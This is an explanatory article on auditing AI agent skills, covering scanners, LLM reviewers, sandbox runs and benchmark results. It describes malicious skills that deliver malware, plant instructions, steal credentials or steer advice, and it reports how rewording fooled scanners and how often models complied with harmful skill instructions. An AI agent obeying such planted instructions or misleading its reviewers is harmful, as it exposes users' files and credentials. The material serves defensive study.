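# Sandbox testing of AI agent skills: what running a skill shows that reading it cannot

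## What an agent skill is and what an audit has to establish

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, scripts and other files that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task, such as filling in a PDF form or reviewing code. An agent here is a language model with tools that let it read files, run commands and use the network. The software around the model, called the harness, loads skills, passes on the model's tool calls and returns their results. Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw are harnesses. Anthropic introduced the skill format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and released it as an open standard that December. Other developers took it up. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found some form of skill system in nine of them.

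Users often install skills written by strangers, and a skill can send a file elsewhere as easily as it can format it, so someone has to check the skill first. An auditor can read the skill's files or run it in a closed environment and watch what happens, and will learn different things from each method.

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent skills, distinguishes skills from tools and prompt templates. A tool is one operation with a fixed interface, such as a web search. A prompt template is a fixed piece of text. A skill has four components, written S = (C, π, T, R). C is the condition for when the skill applies, π is the policy that picks the next action, T is the condition for when to stop, and R is the interface through which the agent or another program can call the skill. The policy may consist of English instructions, code or both. It picks actions based on what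 the agent currently observes and what has happened so far in the session, so identical files can lead to different actions in different surroundings, which makes an auditor's work harder.

### Parts and loading order

Agent Skills' *Specification*, the text of the open standard, requires only one file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a short block of metadata, called the frontmatter, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The frontmatter must give the skill's name and describe, in at most 1,024 characters, what the skill does and when to use it. An author may also add executable code in a scripts folder, further documentation in a references folder, and templates or data in an assets folder.

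The agent loads a skill in stages. When a session starts, the harness copies the name and description of every installed skill into the model's standing instructions, using roughly 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. If a user's request then matches a description, the agent reads that skill's full SKILL.md. It opens the remaining files or runs the scripts only when the instructions require it.

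Anthropic illustrates this with a PDF skill. When a user asks for help with a form, Claude, the company's model, reads SKILL.md, follows its reference to a second file about forms, and can run a bundled Python script that extracts the form's fields. Neither the script nor the PDF has to enter the model's context (the text it is working from), which saves tokens and also means the model can run code it has never read.

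Harnesses sometimes depart from this order. In Claude Code, a skill's author can use a special notation to put a shell command in SKILL.md. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Extend Claude with skills*, the harness runs the command and pastes its output into the text before the model sees any of it, so the model has no chance to object. The same notation does nothing in Anthropic's chat application, so the same skill can behave differently in the two products. Claude Code also normally keeps a skill's instructions in the conversation for the rest of the session, so a skill that the user called up to format one document may still influence the agent during later tasks.

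### Program, prompt and permissions

A skill is both a program and a prompt, because it contains code that a computer executes and text that a language model follows. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a test collection of malicious skills, represents a skill as a pair (M, C), where M is the SKILL.md document and C is the set of scripts, and classifies attacks by which part contains the harmful content. Code injection puts harmful code in the scripts, while prompt injection puts harmful instructions in the prose, which the agent carries out with its ordinary tools. In a mixed attack, the prose has the agent prepare a file that a script then uses, and neither part need look malicious on its own.

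By any of these routes, the harmful action runs with the agent's permissions, which are generally the user's. Unit 42 (2026), the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, found no isolation in OpenClaw between a skill's logic and the agent's permissions. Without exploiting a software vulnerability, a skill can use the agent's files, shell and stored credentials, and can act through accounts where the agent is already logged in.

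According to Anthropic's documentation, the optional allowed-tools field in a skill's frontmatter lets Claude Code use the listed tools without asking the user. It does not restrict the agent to those tools, and all others remain available under the user's ordinary permission settings. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of 163 skills for research work, treats the field as advisory. Of the 100 skills there that fill it in, 99 list file reading, 94 a shell and 92 file writing, so an auditor who searched the field for dangerous powers would flag nearly all of them. The other 63 skills declare no tools but may need just as much access.

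### The registries and ClawHavoc

The public registries that distribute skills grew very fast in the first half of 2026. Koi (2026), a security company, reports that ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, held 2,857 skills around the start of February and over 10,700 by 16 February. Guo and colleagues put it above 64,000 by the middle of the year. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that most of the listings visible in June date from a span of just two months, and that 77.86% of skills had neither a star nor a comment. Other registries are harder to count. Guo and colleagues report over 1.6 million skills on SkillsMP. For skills.sh, which indexes public code repositories, the crawl in *@skills* (2026) found 56,804 skill folders in July, including mirrors and duplicates.

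The Hacker News (2026) reported that at the start of February, ClawHub accepted uploads from anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old. Koi's audit found 341 malicious skills, 335 of them from a single campaign, which the company named ClawHavoc. These skills posed as products such as cryptocurrency trackers and video tools, and their documentation listed a helper program on an outside site as a prerequisite. The program was malware that stole passwords and wallets. By 16 February Koi had raised its count of malicious skills to 824, and Jiang and colleagues put the campaign at nearly 1,200 skills. ClawHub then began scanning every published skill with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*. But in May, Unit 42 found two skills of the same design that the registry had not blocked.

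The ClawHavoc packages contained directions to the malware, not the malware itself. An auditor who overlooked the suspicious prerequisite missed something that a more careful reader would have caught. But no one could have examined the linked program by reading the folder, because the program was not in it. Later disputes about what audits can do are mostly about whether an auditor missed evidence in the folder or the evidence was outside it.

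### Three kinds of audit, and how to score them

Anthropic advises users to read the files of any skill from a less trusted source, with particular attention to code dependencies and outside network addresses. A registry can hold tens of thousands of skills, so software has to do most of that reading. A static audit examines the files using fixed rules or program analysis. A semantic audit uses a language model to judge the files' meaning and purpose. Neither executes the skill. In a sandbox run, an agent executes the skill on a task in an isolated, monitored environment. The auditor then judges the trace, which is the record of the run's tool calls, file and network operations, processes, and agent messages.

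Automated audits of the same skill often disagree. Xiong and Zhang compared three security scanners on 61,990 ClawHub skills that all three had covered, and the scanners' verdicts differed on 23,702 of them, or 38%. To find out which scanner is right, we need skills already known to be malicious or benign. Suppose we have 1,000 such skills, of which 80 are malicious, which is close to the share Koi reported for ClawHub in mid-February. An audit flags 72 of the 80 malicious skills and 92 of the 920 benign ones.

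- Recall is the share of malicious skills that the audit flags: 72 of 80, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of benign skills that it flags: 92 of 920, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged skills that are malicious: 72 of 164, or 44%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.44 × 0.90 / (0.44 + 0.90), or about 59%.

So an audit that catches nine malicious skills in ten still raises more false alarms than true ones. If the same audit were run on 500 malicious and 500 benign skills, with the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision and F1 would both rise to 90%, although the audit had not improved. Precision and F1 depend on how common malicious skills are in the test set, and that proportion can be very different in a research collection and a registry. MalSkillBench, for example, has 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. Recall alone can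 also be misleading. Some tools that Guo and colleagues borrowed from neighbouring fields reached high recall by flagging almost everything, including, in the worst case, 3,979 of the 4,000 benign skills.

### Five questions behind a verdict

These measures all require knowing which skills are malicious. The label "malicious" covers several separate claims, and an auditor can be right about one and wrong about another.

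Take a skill whose description offers to format documents. It reads the user's draft, downloads a style file from the publisher's website and writes a formatted copy. The resources and operations that this advertised task requires make up the skill's capability contract, and an effect that the skill causes outside the contract is a violation. The formatter has a legitimate need both to read files and to use the network, which is also all that a thief would need. An auditor who suspects it of sending private documents to a stranger has five things to find out:

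1. Is a harmful operation present in the package?
2. Can execution reach it?
3. Does it complete?
4. Did the skill cause it?
5. Does it exceed the advertised task?

**Presence** is the question of whether the skill's package contains a harmful operation. A line in one of the formatter's scripts that uploads the user's other documents would count, and so would a sentence in SKILL.md that tells the agent to upload them. Reading is well suited to finding either. But the formatter might receive its harmful instructions in the style file that it downloads. The package would then contain only an ordinary download and no harmful operation, even though running the skill could still send the user's documents off the machine.

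**Reach.** The upload code may sit in a function that nothing calls, left over from an abandoned feature. Or it may run only when a certain condition, called a trigger, is met, such as the draft containing tracked changes or a certain folder existing on the computer. Written instructions can also go unused, because the agent has to open a file before it can follow the instructions in it. If SKILL.md never mentions a reference document, the agent will probably never read it.

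**Completion.** An upload can start and still fail because the receiving server has gone, the user refuses permission or the model declines to continue. Guo and colleagues generated malicious skills, had a real coding agent load each one in a sandbox, and kept only those whose harmful behaviour they could observe. They kept 94.5% of the code-injection skills and 75.8% of the prompt-injection skills, so about a quarter of the prompt-injection skills were not seen to do the harm they were designed to do. A failed upload still reflects badly on the formatter's author, but no data has been stolen.

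An audit has to establish whether the skill caused what happened in a run. Suppose a run of the formatter ends with a private document on an outside server. The user's request may have included sharing it, another installed skill may have sent it, or the agent may have uploaded it unprompted, trying to be helpful. As a control, the auditor can repeat the task from the same starting state without the formatter. If the document is sent out again, the formatter is probably not the cause. A single repetition proves little either way, because a language model does not always act the same way on the same input.

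An audit has to establish whether a skill's actions stay within the scope of its description. The formatter, for example, might send the draft to a conversion service on the web. That upload is expected if the description includes online conversion, but a violation if it specifies formatting on the user's own machine. The network record looks the same in both cases, so the auditor has to compare the skill's behavior with its description, which is often vague enough to leave the answer open to dispute.

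Unit 42 describes a real case of this sort, a ClawHub skill that compared banks, brokerages and other financial services. Its instructions required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server before answering any financial question, and to always pass on the list's referral-tracking links. The publisher could change the list, and with it the agent's advice, at any time after installation. Unit 42 classed the skill as malicious, although the agent broke into nothing and anyone could read the instruction about the links in SKILL.md. Someone who considers referral links a normal way to pay for product comparisons could accept every fact about what the skill did and still dispute that verdict.

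## How scanners and language-model reviewers read a skill

Most skill scanners combine several techniques and list all the findings in one report, but the techniques differ in what they can establish. A match on a suspicious phrase shows only that the phrase is in the folder, while a traced path from a password to an outgoing web request shows how a theft could happen. Two open-source scanners, NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* and Cisco's *Skill Scanner*, together use nearly every available technique.

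### Pattern rules

A pattern rule describes a piece of text, and a program searches the skill's files for matches. Some rules are written in YARA, a language malware analysts use to describe malicious files by the strings and bytes they contain. The program lists the matches, typically with a file, a line number and a severity for each. SkillSpector's catalogue has 64 patterns in 16 categories, ranging from commands to ignore safety constraints to dependencies whose names resemble those of popular packages. Some of these patterns rely on the more elaborate methods described below.

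SkillSpector turns its findings into a risk score from 0 to 100. A critical finding adds 50 points, a high one 25, a medium one 10 and a low one 5, and the total rises by 30% if the skill contains executable scripts. SkillSpector advises against installing a skill that scores above 50. Four medium findings in a skill with a script come to 52. A legitimate skill could produce those four findings if it sends data to an outside address, omits a permissions field, has a description that matches common words, and sets no limit on resource use. The score is a weighted count of suspicious features, so it doesn't measure the probability that the skill is malicious.

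A match shows only that certain text is present, so a pattern-based scanner cannot tell a harmful instruction from a warning against it. Snyk, which sells a competing product, describes one such scanner that flagged its own package as dangerous because the package's reference files contained the patterns the scanner searches for. A scanner can also easily miss a harmful request phrased in words that no rule lists. A better reader could correct both errors, because the relevant sentence is in the file.

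### Syntax trees

A parser can use a programming language's grammar to turn a script into a tree that shows which words are commands, arguments or comments. Searching the tree avoids some of the mistakes of plain text search. For instance, a text search for "eval" matches the word in a comment, where it does nothing, as well as calls to Python's eval function, which executes whatever text the script passes to it.

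SkillSpector searches the tree for eight kinds of call, including those that execute text as code, start other programs or load modules whose names the script computes as it runs. The output is again a list of locations with severities. A finding shows that the operation exists as working code, but not that anything ever calls the function containing it or that it is harmful. SkillSpector rates starting another program as high severity, but a document formatter may have to do that to use a file converter.

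The method also needs code that the parser can read. NVIDIA says that SkillSpector cannot analyse compiled files, encrypted files or text inside images.

### Data flow from source to sink

Reading a password and sending a web request may each be harmless, but an auditor worries when the password ends up in the request. Data-flow analysis, also called taint analysis, looks for such connections. The analyst lists sources, where sensitive data enters a program (files, environment variables, stored credentials), and sinks, where data can do damage (network requests, commands that execute code). The analysis tool then follows each value from the sources through assignments and conversions and reports any path that reaches a sink.

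Tracing the data flow in a script that reads an access key, encodes it and posts it to a server gives a chain of three steps. SkillSpector rates a flow of credentials to the network as critical. Cisco's scanner traces flows in Python files and has a separate engine for chains of shell commands.

Such a chain is stronger evidence than two separate findings because it partly answers the question of reach. It shows that the code contains a route from the secret to the outside, but not that a run would take it. How far an analyser can follow data also depends on the programming language. The analyser in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) follows data between functions in Python, but in JavaScript and shell scripts it only matches sources and sinks in the same file. If one file reads the credentials and another sends them, it can miss the connection.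 The evidence is still in the package, and a more thorough analyser would find it.

Their analyser also records the type of source and sink but not the destination, so requests to the skill's own service and to a stranger's server produce the same chain.

### What "behavioural" means in a product description

Three tools work out what code could do from its text, without executing it, but call this analysis behavioural, which suggests that the skill was run. SkillSpector's "Behavioral AST" (abstract syntax tree) category consists of the eight kinds of call above, and NVIDIA lists the lack of dynamic execution among the tool's limitations. The "behavioral" engine in Cisco's scanner analyses data flow in Python files. Cisco also advertises "behavioral code scanning" in its scanner for MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents over a shared protocol. That scanner gives a language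 model evidence from static analysis of the code.

### Antivirus lookup

An antivirus lookup starts with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing one character of a file changes its hash. VirusTotal stores the verdicts of many antivirus engines on files that people have submitted. Searching it for a hash returns either the earlier verdicts on that file or "no record".

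A hash match is strong evidence about that exact file, but no match means only that nobody has submitted the file before. According to OpenClaw, when someone publishes a skill on ClawHub, the registry packs it into a ZIP file with information about its publisher and version history, then looks up the hash of the whole bundle. The same skill republished from a different account therefore has a new hash and needs a fresh analysis.

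For that fresh analysis, VirusTotal (2026) has Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, read the entire skill, starting with SKILL.md and continuing to the scripts and resources it refers to. "Checked with VirusTotal" can therefore mean either a comparison of file fingerprints (hashes) or a language model's review. By default, VirusTotal's own plug-in for OpenClaw checks only the fingerprints of instruction files such as SKILL.md, so that private prompts stay on the user's machine. Cisco's scanner sends VirusTotal the hashes of binary files and uploads unknown ones only if the user asks it to. Under either tool's default settings, VirusTotal does not analyse a newly written SKILL.md.

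### A language model as reviewer

In a semantic audit, a language model reads the skill's instructions and scripts and returns a verdict, usually with an explanation and sometimes with a stated confidence. This is the only technique here that can assess whether an action fits the advertised task, because the model can read the description and the code together.

SkillSpector has an optional second stage in which a language model discards false alarms from the first. NVIDIA reports precision of about 87% with this stage but does not name the skills it used to measure this. Cisco's scanner can run its model several times and keep only the findings that most runs agree on. Unlike a parser, a language-model reviewer can be misled by instructions in the text it reviews. NVIDIA's prompt includes protections against this.

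Cisco argues that methods should be combined because rules cannot judge whether a network call is expected, while language models can miss subtle data paths and report connections that do not exist in the code. Wu and colleagues give an example of models missing such a path. A skill for editing presentations declared only file access, but one line in a 38-kilobyte script decoded a block of text and executed it, which gave an outside computer a command line on the user's machine. Although the folder contained everything needed for the right verdict, Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the skill safe, with a confidence of 0.82. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled it safe, with the explanation that the decoding and code execution were necessary for the skill's core function. A fixed rule that looks for decoding followed by execution caught the malicious code.

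### Behavioral Integrity Verification

Wu and colleagues at Palo Alto Networks combined most of these techniques into Behavioral Integrity Verification (BIV), a method that compares what a skill declares with what its files contain. BIV divides a skill into metadata, code and instructions, and describes all three using the same list of 29 capabilities, such as reading project files, making outgoing web requests or transmitting credentials.

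The declared capabilities, D, come from the metadata. The actual capabilities, A, come from the code and the instructions. Parsers and pattern rules do part of the extraction, and a language model does the rest. The model has to quote a passage for every capability it claims, and a program deletes the claim if the quotation does not occur in the skill. BIV then computes two differences:

- U = A \ D, the capabilities that a skill has but does not declare
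- O = D \ A, the capabilities that it declares but does not have

Suppose a document formatter's metadata declares that it reads and writes files, but its script also makes web requests. Then U contains web requests and O is empty. If the metadata had declared web requests, U would be empty too, even if the script sent every draft to an attacker. The comparison itself can't detect harm done with declared capabilities, but BIV also records data flows and four dangerous combinations of capabilities, which might still raise suspicion.

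BIV does not run any skills, despite the words "behavioral" and "actual". Wu and colleagues describe it as static-only, and they call the skills it flags candidates for review, not confirmed exploits. The paper mentions one dynamic run, used to clean up the test data. Of 56 supposedly malicious skills retrieved from an earlier collection, they removed 12 as possibly mislabelled because neither running nor reading them revealed malicious behaviour.

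An early 2026 run of BIV on 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's registry found 250,706 mismatches. The headline figure is that 80.0% of skills had at least one, but this counts by skill name and leaves out mismatches that fit none of the study's clusters. Counting each skill separately and including all mismatches raises the figure to 91.0%.

Mismatches are therefore normal in skills and are weak evidence of malice. Wu and colleagues sorted 163,754 of them by probable cause, using 15 fixed rules for just under half and Claude Opus 4.6 for the rest. They attributed 81.1% to developer oversight, such as poor documentation, and 18.9% to adversarial intent. They also predicted multi-stage attack chains, such as reading a credential and then sending it out, in 2,490 skills, or 5.0% of the registry. Two such patterns appear in 70.5% of those skills, although *Trust No Skill*, Unit 42's shorter account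 of the work, gives 88%.

There is some evidence that the capability extraction is reliable. Two people independently examined 150 mismatches, and both reached a decision on 122. The evidence supported the claimed capability in 87.7% to 97.5% of those 122, depending on how their disagreements are counted. Two language models from outside the pipeline checked a different sample and upheld only 61.1% of the claims. Nobody validated the labels for intent, and some of those results follow from the labeling rules. For example, 96% of undeclared instruction-level threats count as adversarial, but the first of the 15 rules assigns every capability of that type to instruction hijacking, an adversarial category. The 18.9% is best read as an estimate of how much looks hostile when read.

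Wu and colleagues also used BIV as a detector. A language model reads the skill and the extracted evidence, then gives a verdict, and a fixed rule overrides a "safe" verdict if the evidence reaches a high risk level. On 404 malicious and 502 benign skills, this detector had 92.8% recall and a false-positive rate of 2.2%. The same model without the evidence or the override had 68.8% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Cisco's "behavioral" engine alone had 34.7% recall and a false-positive rate of 18.1%.

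The comparison between the first two is convincing because both used Claude Opus 4.6. The 92.8% figure is less convincing because Wu and colleagues generated 360 of the 404 malicious skills themselves, following published attack methods. On the 44 real ones, BIV caught 28 and the model alone caught 14. BIV caught 38 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, but 44 skills are too few to rank the models reliably.

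### Twelve scanner configurations on MalSkillBench

MalSkillBench allows a broader comparison. Guo and colleagues tested 12 configurations of skill scanners on all of its 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills.

| Configuration | Method | Recall | False alarms (of 4,000) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full | Rules and language model | 98.4% | 937 | 80.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, LLM | Rules and language model | 92.7% | 1,465 | 71.4% |
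| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 620 | 84.6% |
| SkillScan-Security | Rules | 84.0% | 2,542 | 56.6% |
| LLM Guard | Language model | 44.6% | 1,215 | 59.1% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, static | Rules | 35.6% | 384 | 78.5% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 82 | 93.2% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, static | Rules | 28.7% | 548 | 67.3% |
| VirusTotal | Many engines | 21.6% | 4 | 99.5% |
| Panguard Skill Auditor, static | Rules | 18.6% | 229 | 76.2% |
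| SkillScan | Rules | 14.5% | 244 | 70.0% |
| Skill Security Scan | Rules | 8.7% | 858 | 28.5% |

Cisco's and Sentry's scanners were each tested with and without a language model, which shows what the model adds. Adding it to Sentry's scanner raised recall from 28.7% to 98.4% and false alarms from 548 to 937. In Cisco's, recall rose from 35.6% to 92.7% and false alarms nearly quadrupled. Rules alone did badly in most cases. Skill Security Scan flagged 21% of the benign skills and under 9% of the malicious ones, so a skill it flagged in this test set was probably benign.

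The precision column is inflated for every scanner because about half of the test set is malicious. If 80 skills in 1,000 were malicious, as in the example in the previous section, Sentry's full mode would flag about 79 of them along with 216 benign ones, for a precision of 27%. VirusTotal would flag 17 malicious skills and about one benign skill. But VirusTotal's false alarm count may be misleadingly low, because the 4,000 benign skills come from ClawHub and had passed the registry's security screening, which uses VirusTotal. Skills that VirusTotal flagged may never have entered the benign set.

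Most scanners' detection rates depend on whether the harmful content is in a skill's code or its instructions. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of skills with harmful code and 74.8% of those with harmful instructions. The corresponding rates were 96.5% and 83.1% for Cisco's language-model mode, and 46.9% and 18.7% for its static mode. AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's language-model mode did worst on content manipulation, where a skill has the agent put false or biased material into its answers. They caught 35.8% and 32.1% of those skills, respectively.

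Sentry's full mode is an exception, but the paper's abstract is misleading about it. The abstract ties the 98.4% recall to code injection and reports a collapse on prompt injection. In the detailed results, 98.4% is the recall over all malicious skills, and the scanner caught 99.8% of the code-injection skills and 97.6% of the prompt-injection skills. A scanner can therefore detect prompt injection by reading files. The three strongest configurations used small models (Claude Haiku 4.5 for Sentry and GPT-5.4-mini for the other two), so larger models might well do better.

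### Why VirusTotal looks better on skills from the wild

Of the 3,944 malicious skills, 703 are real ones that Guo and colleagues collected from public registries. They generated nearly all the rest to cover a wide range of attacks. VirusTotal's recall is 21.6% on all the malicious skills and 87.9% on the real ones alone, where Cisco's language-model mode reaches 98.2%. Snyk's scanner also has higher recall on the real skills (77.2%, up from 28.7%), while AI-Infra-Guard's is lower (74.0%, down from 86.6%).

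The 703 real skills are very similar. Two accounts published 569 of them, and 607 use ClawHavoc's method of listing malware as a prerequisite. (The abstract describes a single cryptocurrency-theft campaign, but in the detailed count 247 of the skills, or 35%, target cryptocurrency.) Once antivirus engines recognise a campaign's programs and download chains, they can detect them in hundreds of skills. Guo and colleagues classify 609 of the skills as malware delivery, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of these. Among the other real skills, it caught 3 of the 18 that send out data and 3 of the 33 that steal credentials.

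Nearly all of VirusTotal's catches among the real skills were malware delivery. It caught about 618 of the 703 skills, and about 605 of those catches were malware delivery. That leaves roughly 13 catches among the other 94 skills, or 14%. Among the 3,241 malicious skills from outside the wild sample, it caught about 7%.

How Guo and colleagues gathered the real skills probably adds to the effect. They started from public reports of malicious skills, then looked for others by the same authors or on similar topics. This procedure finds more of what people have already reported, and had little chance of finding a malicious skill that nobody had noticed. Antivirus engines recognise reported malware best.

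VirusTotal's recall depends on which attacks it is tested against, so the 21.6% figure does not invalidate the 87.9% one. The generated skills are spread roughly evenly over 108 combinations of attack type, behaviour and placement, but real attackers do not spread their efforts evenly. The higher figure is more relevant to a user who worries about the campaigns of early 2026, though it would stop being relevant as soon as attackers changed their method.

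### The same action in two skills

Suppose two skills both ask for the user's GitHub access token, read it from an environment variable and put it in a web request. The first is described as a tool for filing bug reports on GitHub, which it cannot do without the token. The second is described as a document formatter, which has no use for the token, so asking for it looks like theft. Pattern rules, syntax trees and data-flow analysis could produce identical findings for both skills.

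This can lead to errors. For example, one BIV rule classifies a mismatch as credential theft when a credential occurs together with outgoing network traffic. If the bug-report skill's declaration left out its use of credentials, the rule could misclassify this legitimate skill as credential theft. BIV does not record where the data goes, so nothing in the chain would show that the token went only to GitHub.

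A rule-based scanner can respond to this problem by flagging every skill that handles tokens, runs shell commands or installs helper programs. That would catch most skills that steal, but it would also flag a large part of any registry. Xiong and Zhang found evidence of privileged actions in 85.06% of the ClawHub skills whose files they could read. Alternatively, the scanner can flag a skill only when the evidence is unambiguous, such as known malware. Snyk and VirusTotal come close to this approach, with 82 and 4 false alarms, and they miss most of the malicious skills.

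A language model can do better because it can assess whether a formatter needs a GitHub token. But it can judge wrongly, and Guo and colleagues found that the language-model scanners often flagged benign skills that had good reason to request tokens or install helpers. Instructions pose the same problem as code. An honest skill, like a malicious one, may assign the agent a role, specify the format of its answers and set a goal, and a reviewer has to decide whether these serve the advertised task.

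Adding more scanners does not remove the trade-off. Guo and colleagues added a software-package scanner and a prompt-injection detector to each of Sentry's full mode and AI-Infra-Guard, choosing the best pair for each way of combining the results. Flagging a skill when any of the three tools flagged it left Sentry's F1 almost unchanged, at 88.5% compared with 88.6%. Requiring all three to agree cut the false-positive rate to between 1.2% and 1.6%, but recall fell to about 36%. The added tools look for dangerous code or manipulative prompts, and neither compares a skill's requests with the task it advertises.

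## Why reading a skill cannot settle what it will do

Scanners and language-model reviewers miss many malicious skills. Often the evidence was in the skill's folder, but the auditor skipped the file, had no room for it or accepted an innocent explanation. A better reader could avoid these mistakes, so a miss does not by itself show a limit of reading. But even a perfect reader could not always predict what a skill will do, because no general method can work out what every program will do, and a skill's behaviour also depends on a model, a computer and outside servers that are not in the folder.

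### Failures a better reader could correct

Some scanners miss harmful instructions because they never open the file that contains them. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) tests skills whose harmful instructions are in pictures that teach the agent a task. It ran five public scanners, in their default settings, on 28 clean skills and 36 compromised versions of them. No scanner flagged more than 11.1% of the compromised versions, and most of those alerts concerned content that was already in the clean originals. The scanners mainly read text and code. A scanner that passed the pictures to a model able to read them would at least have access to the harmful instructions.

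Even SKILL.md can go unread. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) examined the source code of 11 agents and found only two that scan skills at installation. OpenClaw's scanner ignores SKILL.md, and the scanner in Hermes, another agent, only checks it against word patterns. The ClawHub registry uses a language model to read the file, but someone who installs an OpenClaw skill from elsewhere may get no check of its instructions.

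Some skills are too long for a language model to review in one pass. The scanner in *Scan Before You Install* (2026) sends all of a skill's instruction documents to a model in one request, and it left out 34 of 1,587 skills because their documents exceeded 120,000 characters. In *Context Matters* (2026), complete skills did not fit into the reviewing model's context, so a script extracted the parts that seemed relevant and passed only those to the model. Reading a skill in several passes would solve this but cost more.

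A reviewer can also read the whole skill and still be misled by its documentation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated a hidden command in the presentation-editing skill that Wu and colleagues examined as necessary for the skill's work. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, cite a study by Saha and colleagues in which changes to a skill's wording got it past static and language-model scanners in 36.5% to 100% of attempts. One remedy is to judge the operations without the description. Taneja and Weber's gate, which checks each of an agent's commands just before it runs, receives only the command, so reassuring documentation cannot influence it.

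These failures may well account for most of the malicious skills that scanners miss today, but they are reasons to read more files, and more sceptically, rather than evidence that anyone has to run the skill.

### Rice's theorem

Computability theory, the study of which problems an algorithm can solve, sets a limit on what reading a program can establish. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved this limit for sets of non-negative integers. A set is recursively enumerable if some program can list its members, perhaps without ever finishing. If some recursively enumerable sets have a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the set that program lists has the property.

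Textbooks usually state Rice's theorem in terms of the functions that programs compute. Let φ₀, φ₁, φ₂, … be a standard numbering of all partial computable functions, where "partial" means that a program may run forever on some inputs. Let C be a collection that contains some of these functions but not all of them. Then no algorithm can decide, for every n, whether φₙ belongs to C.

The theorem concerns what a program computes, not the text of its code. For example, it doesn't apply to whether a script contains the word "eval", which a simple search can determine. To apply the theorem to audits, we can count a program's uploads as part of its output.

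The usual proof shows that a perfect auditor could solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes on a given input. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm answers it for all programs. Suppose that a scanner could take any script and say correctly whether the script would ever upload a private file. Now take any program *a* and any input *i*, and write a new script with two steps:

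1. Simulate *a* on input *i*, suppressing any uploads that *a* itself attempts.
2. Upload a private file.

The new script reaches its second step and uploads the file if *a* finishes on *i*, but never does if *a* runs for ever. We could therefore use the perfect scanner on the new script to find out whether *a* finishes on *i*, without running *a*. No algorithm can do that for every *a* and *i*, so the perfect scanner cannot exist.

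Rice's own proof works differently. If an algorithm could decide a property, then one program could list every program that has it, and another could list every program that lacks it. Rice showed that such a complete list is possible only if it includes the programs that generate the set of all non-negative integers. Those programs would have to be on both lists, which is a contradiction.

Rice adds: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." Many skill scripts are short, and a competent reader can say exactly what they do. The theorem only rules out a method that gives the right answer for every possible script. (Real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking the theorem does not apply to them, but checking every state that a computer could be in is not feasible.)

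An analyser can also avoid the theorem by leaving some cases undecided. A sound analysis, in the sense used here, approves a script only if the script is safe, so its approval is a proof of safety. It rejects every script it cannot decide. If a formatter's script always contacts one fixed address, the analyser can verify that. If the script computes the address as it runs, the analyser may have to assume that the script could contact any server and reject it, which is a false alarm if the address is always harmless.

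Running a script does not get around Rice's theorem either. If the two-step script above has uploaded nothing after a day, *a* may need another day. A finite run can show that an upload happens, but not that it never will. The theorem is therefore a weak argument for sandbox runs, though there are better ones.

### A model interprets the instructions

A script does the same thing each time if its inputs and surroundings are the same. A language model generally picks its words, and therefore its actions, partly at random. Even with everything else fixed, a skill's behaviour is then a probability distribution over traces:

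P(trace | skill, task, model, harness, environment)

The probability of a violation is the sum of the probabilities of all traces that contain one. Someone who reads the package knows only the first of the five conditions. The other four, including the environment (the computer on which everything runs), can change while the package stays the same.

Suppose a document formatter's instructions end with "remove temporary files when you are done". One model deletes the two files it created, while another empties a folder of other programs' temporary files. A reader can see that the instruction allows both readings, but can't tell how often a particular model will act on the second.

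To measure how far an agent departs from a skill's text, Taneja and Weber had Claude Sonnet 5 follow the documentation of 39 real skills in throwaway containers and recorded 144 commands. Only two appeared word for word in the documentation. Another 92 were new commands of a kind found in the documentation, and the remaining 50, or 34.7%, were of a kind that appeared in none of its code blocks. The agent added checks, redirected output and split one step into three.

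The result is less alarming than it sounds, because all 50 unexpected commands were classed as ordinary shell commands, and the agent never turned a documented step into a more dangerous kind of action. The comparison also covered only code blocks, so a reviewer who read the surrounding prose might have anticipated some of the 50. Taneja and Weber had also picked skills whose code blocks contained at least one action of a more specific kind than an ordinary shell command, which is true of only a small minority of skills. The experiment shows that a reviewer cannot predict the commands, though in this sample the reviewer would not have underestimated the danger.

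Models differ much more in how they respond to harmful instructions. *ClawSafety* (2026) tested such instructions in skills on OpenClaw, and the attacks succeeded 55% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 90% of the time against GPT-5.1. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) tested six other models nine times each, with the same harmful request and the same three pairs of skills. Three models complied all nine times, and Qwen3.7-Max complied once. The skills do not explain the compliance, because in a control test the six models complied most often with no skills installed. Even so, testing the package with one model would have given an auditor a poor idea of what another would do.

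General competence is not a good guide either. *V3AST-Bench* (2026), a coding-agent safety test that does not involve skills, compared Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness. Both passed 97.2% of the matching competence tests, but the success rates of attacks against them differed by 39.3 percentage points.

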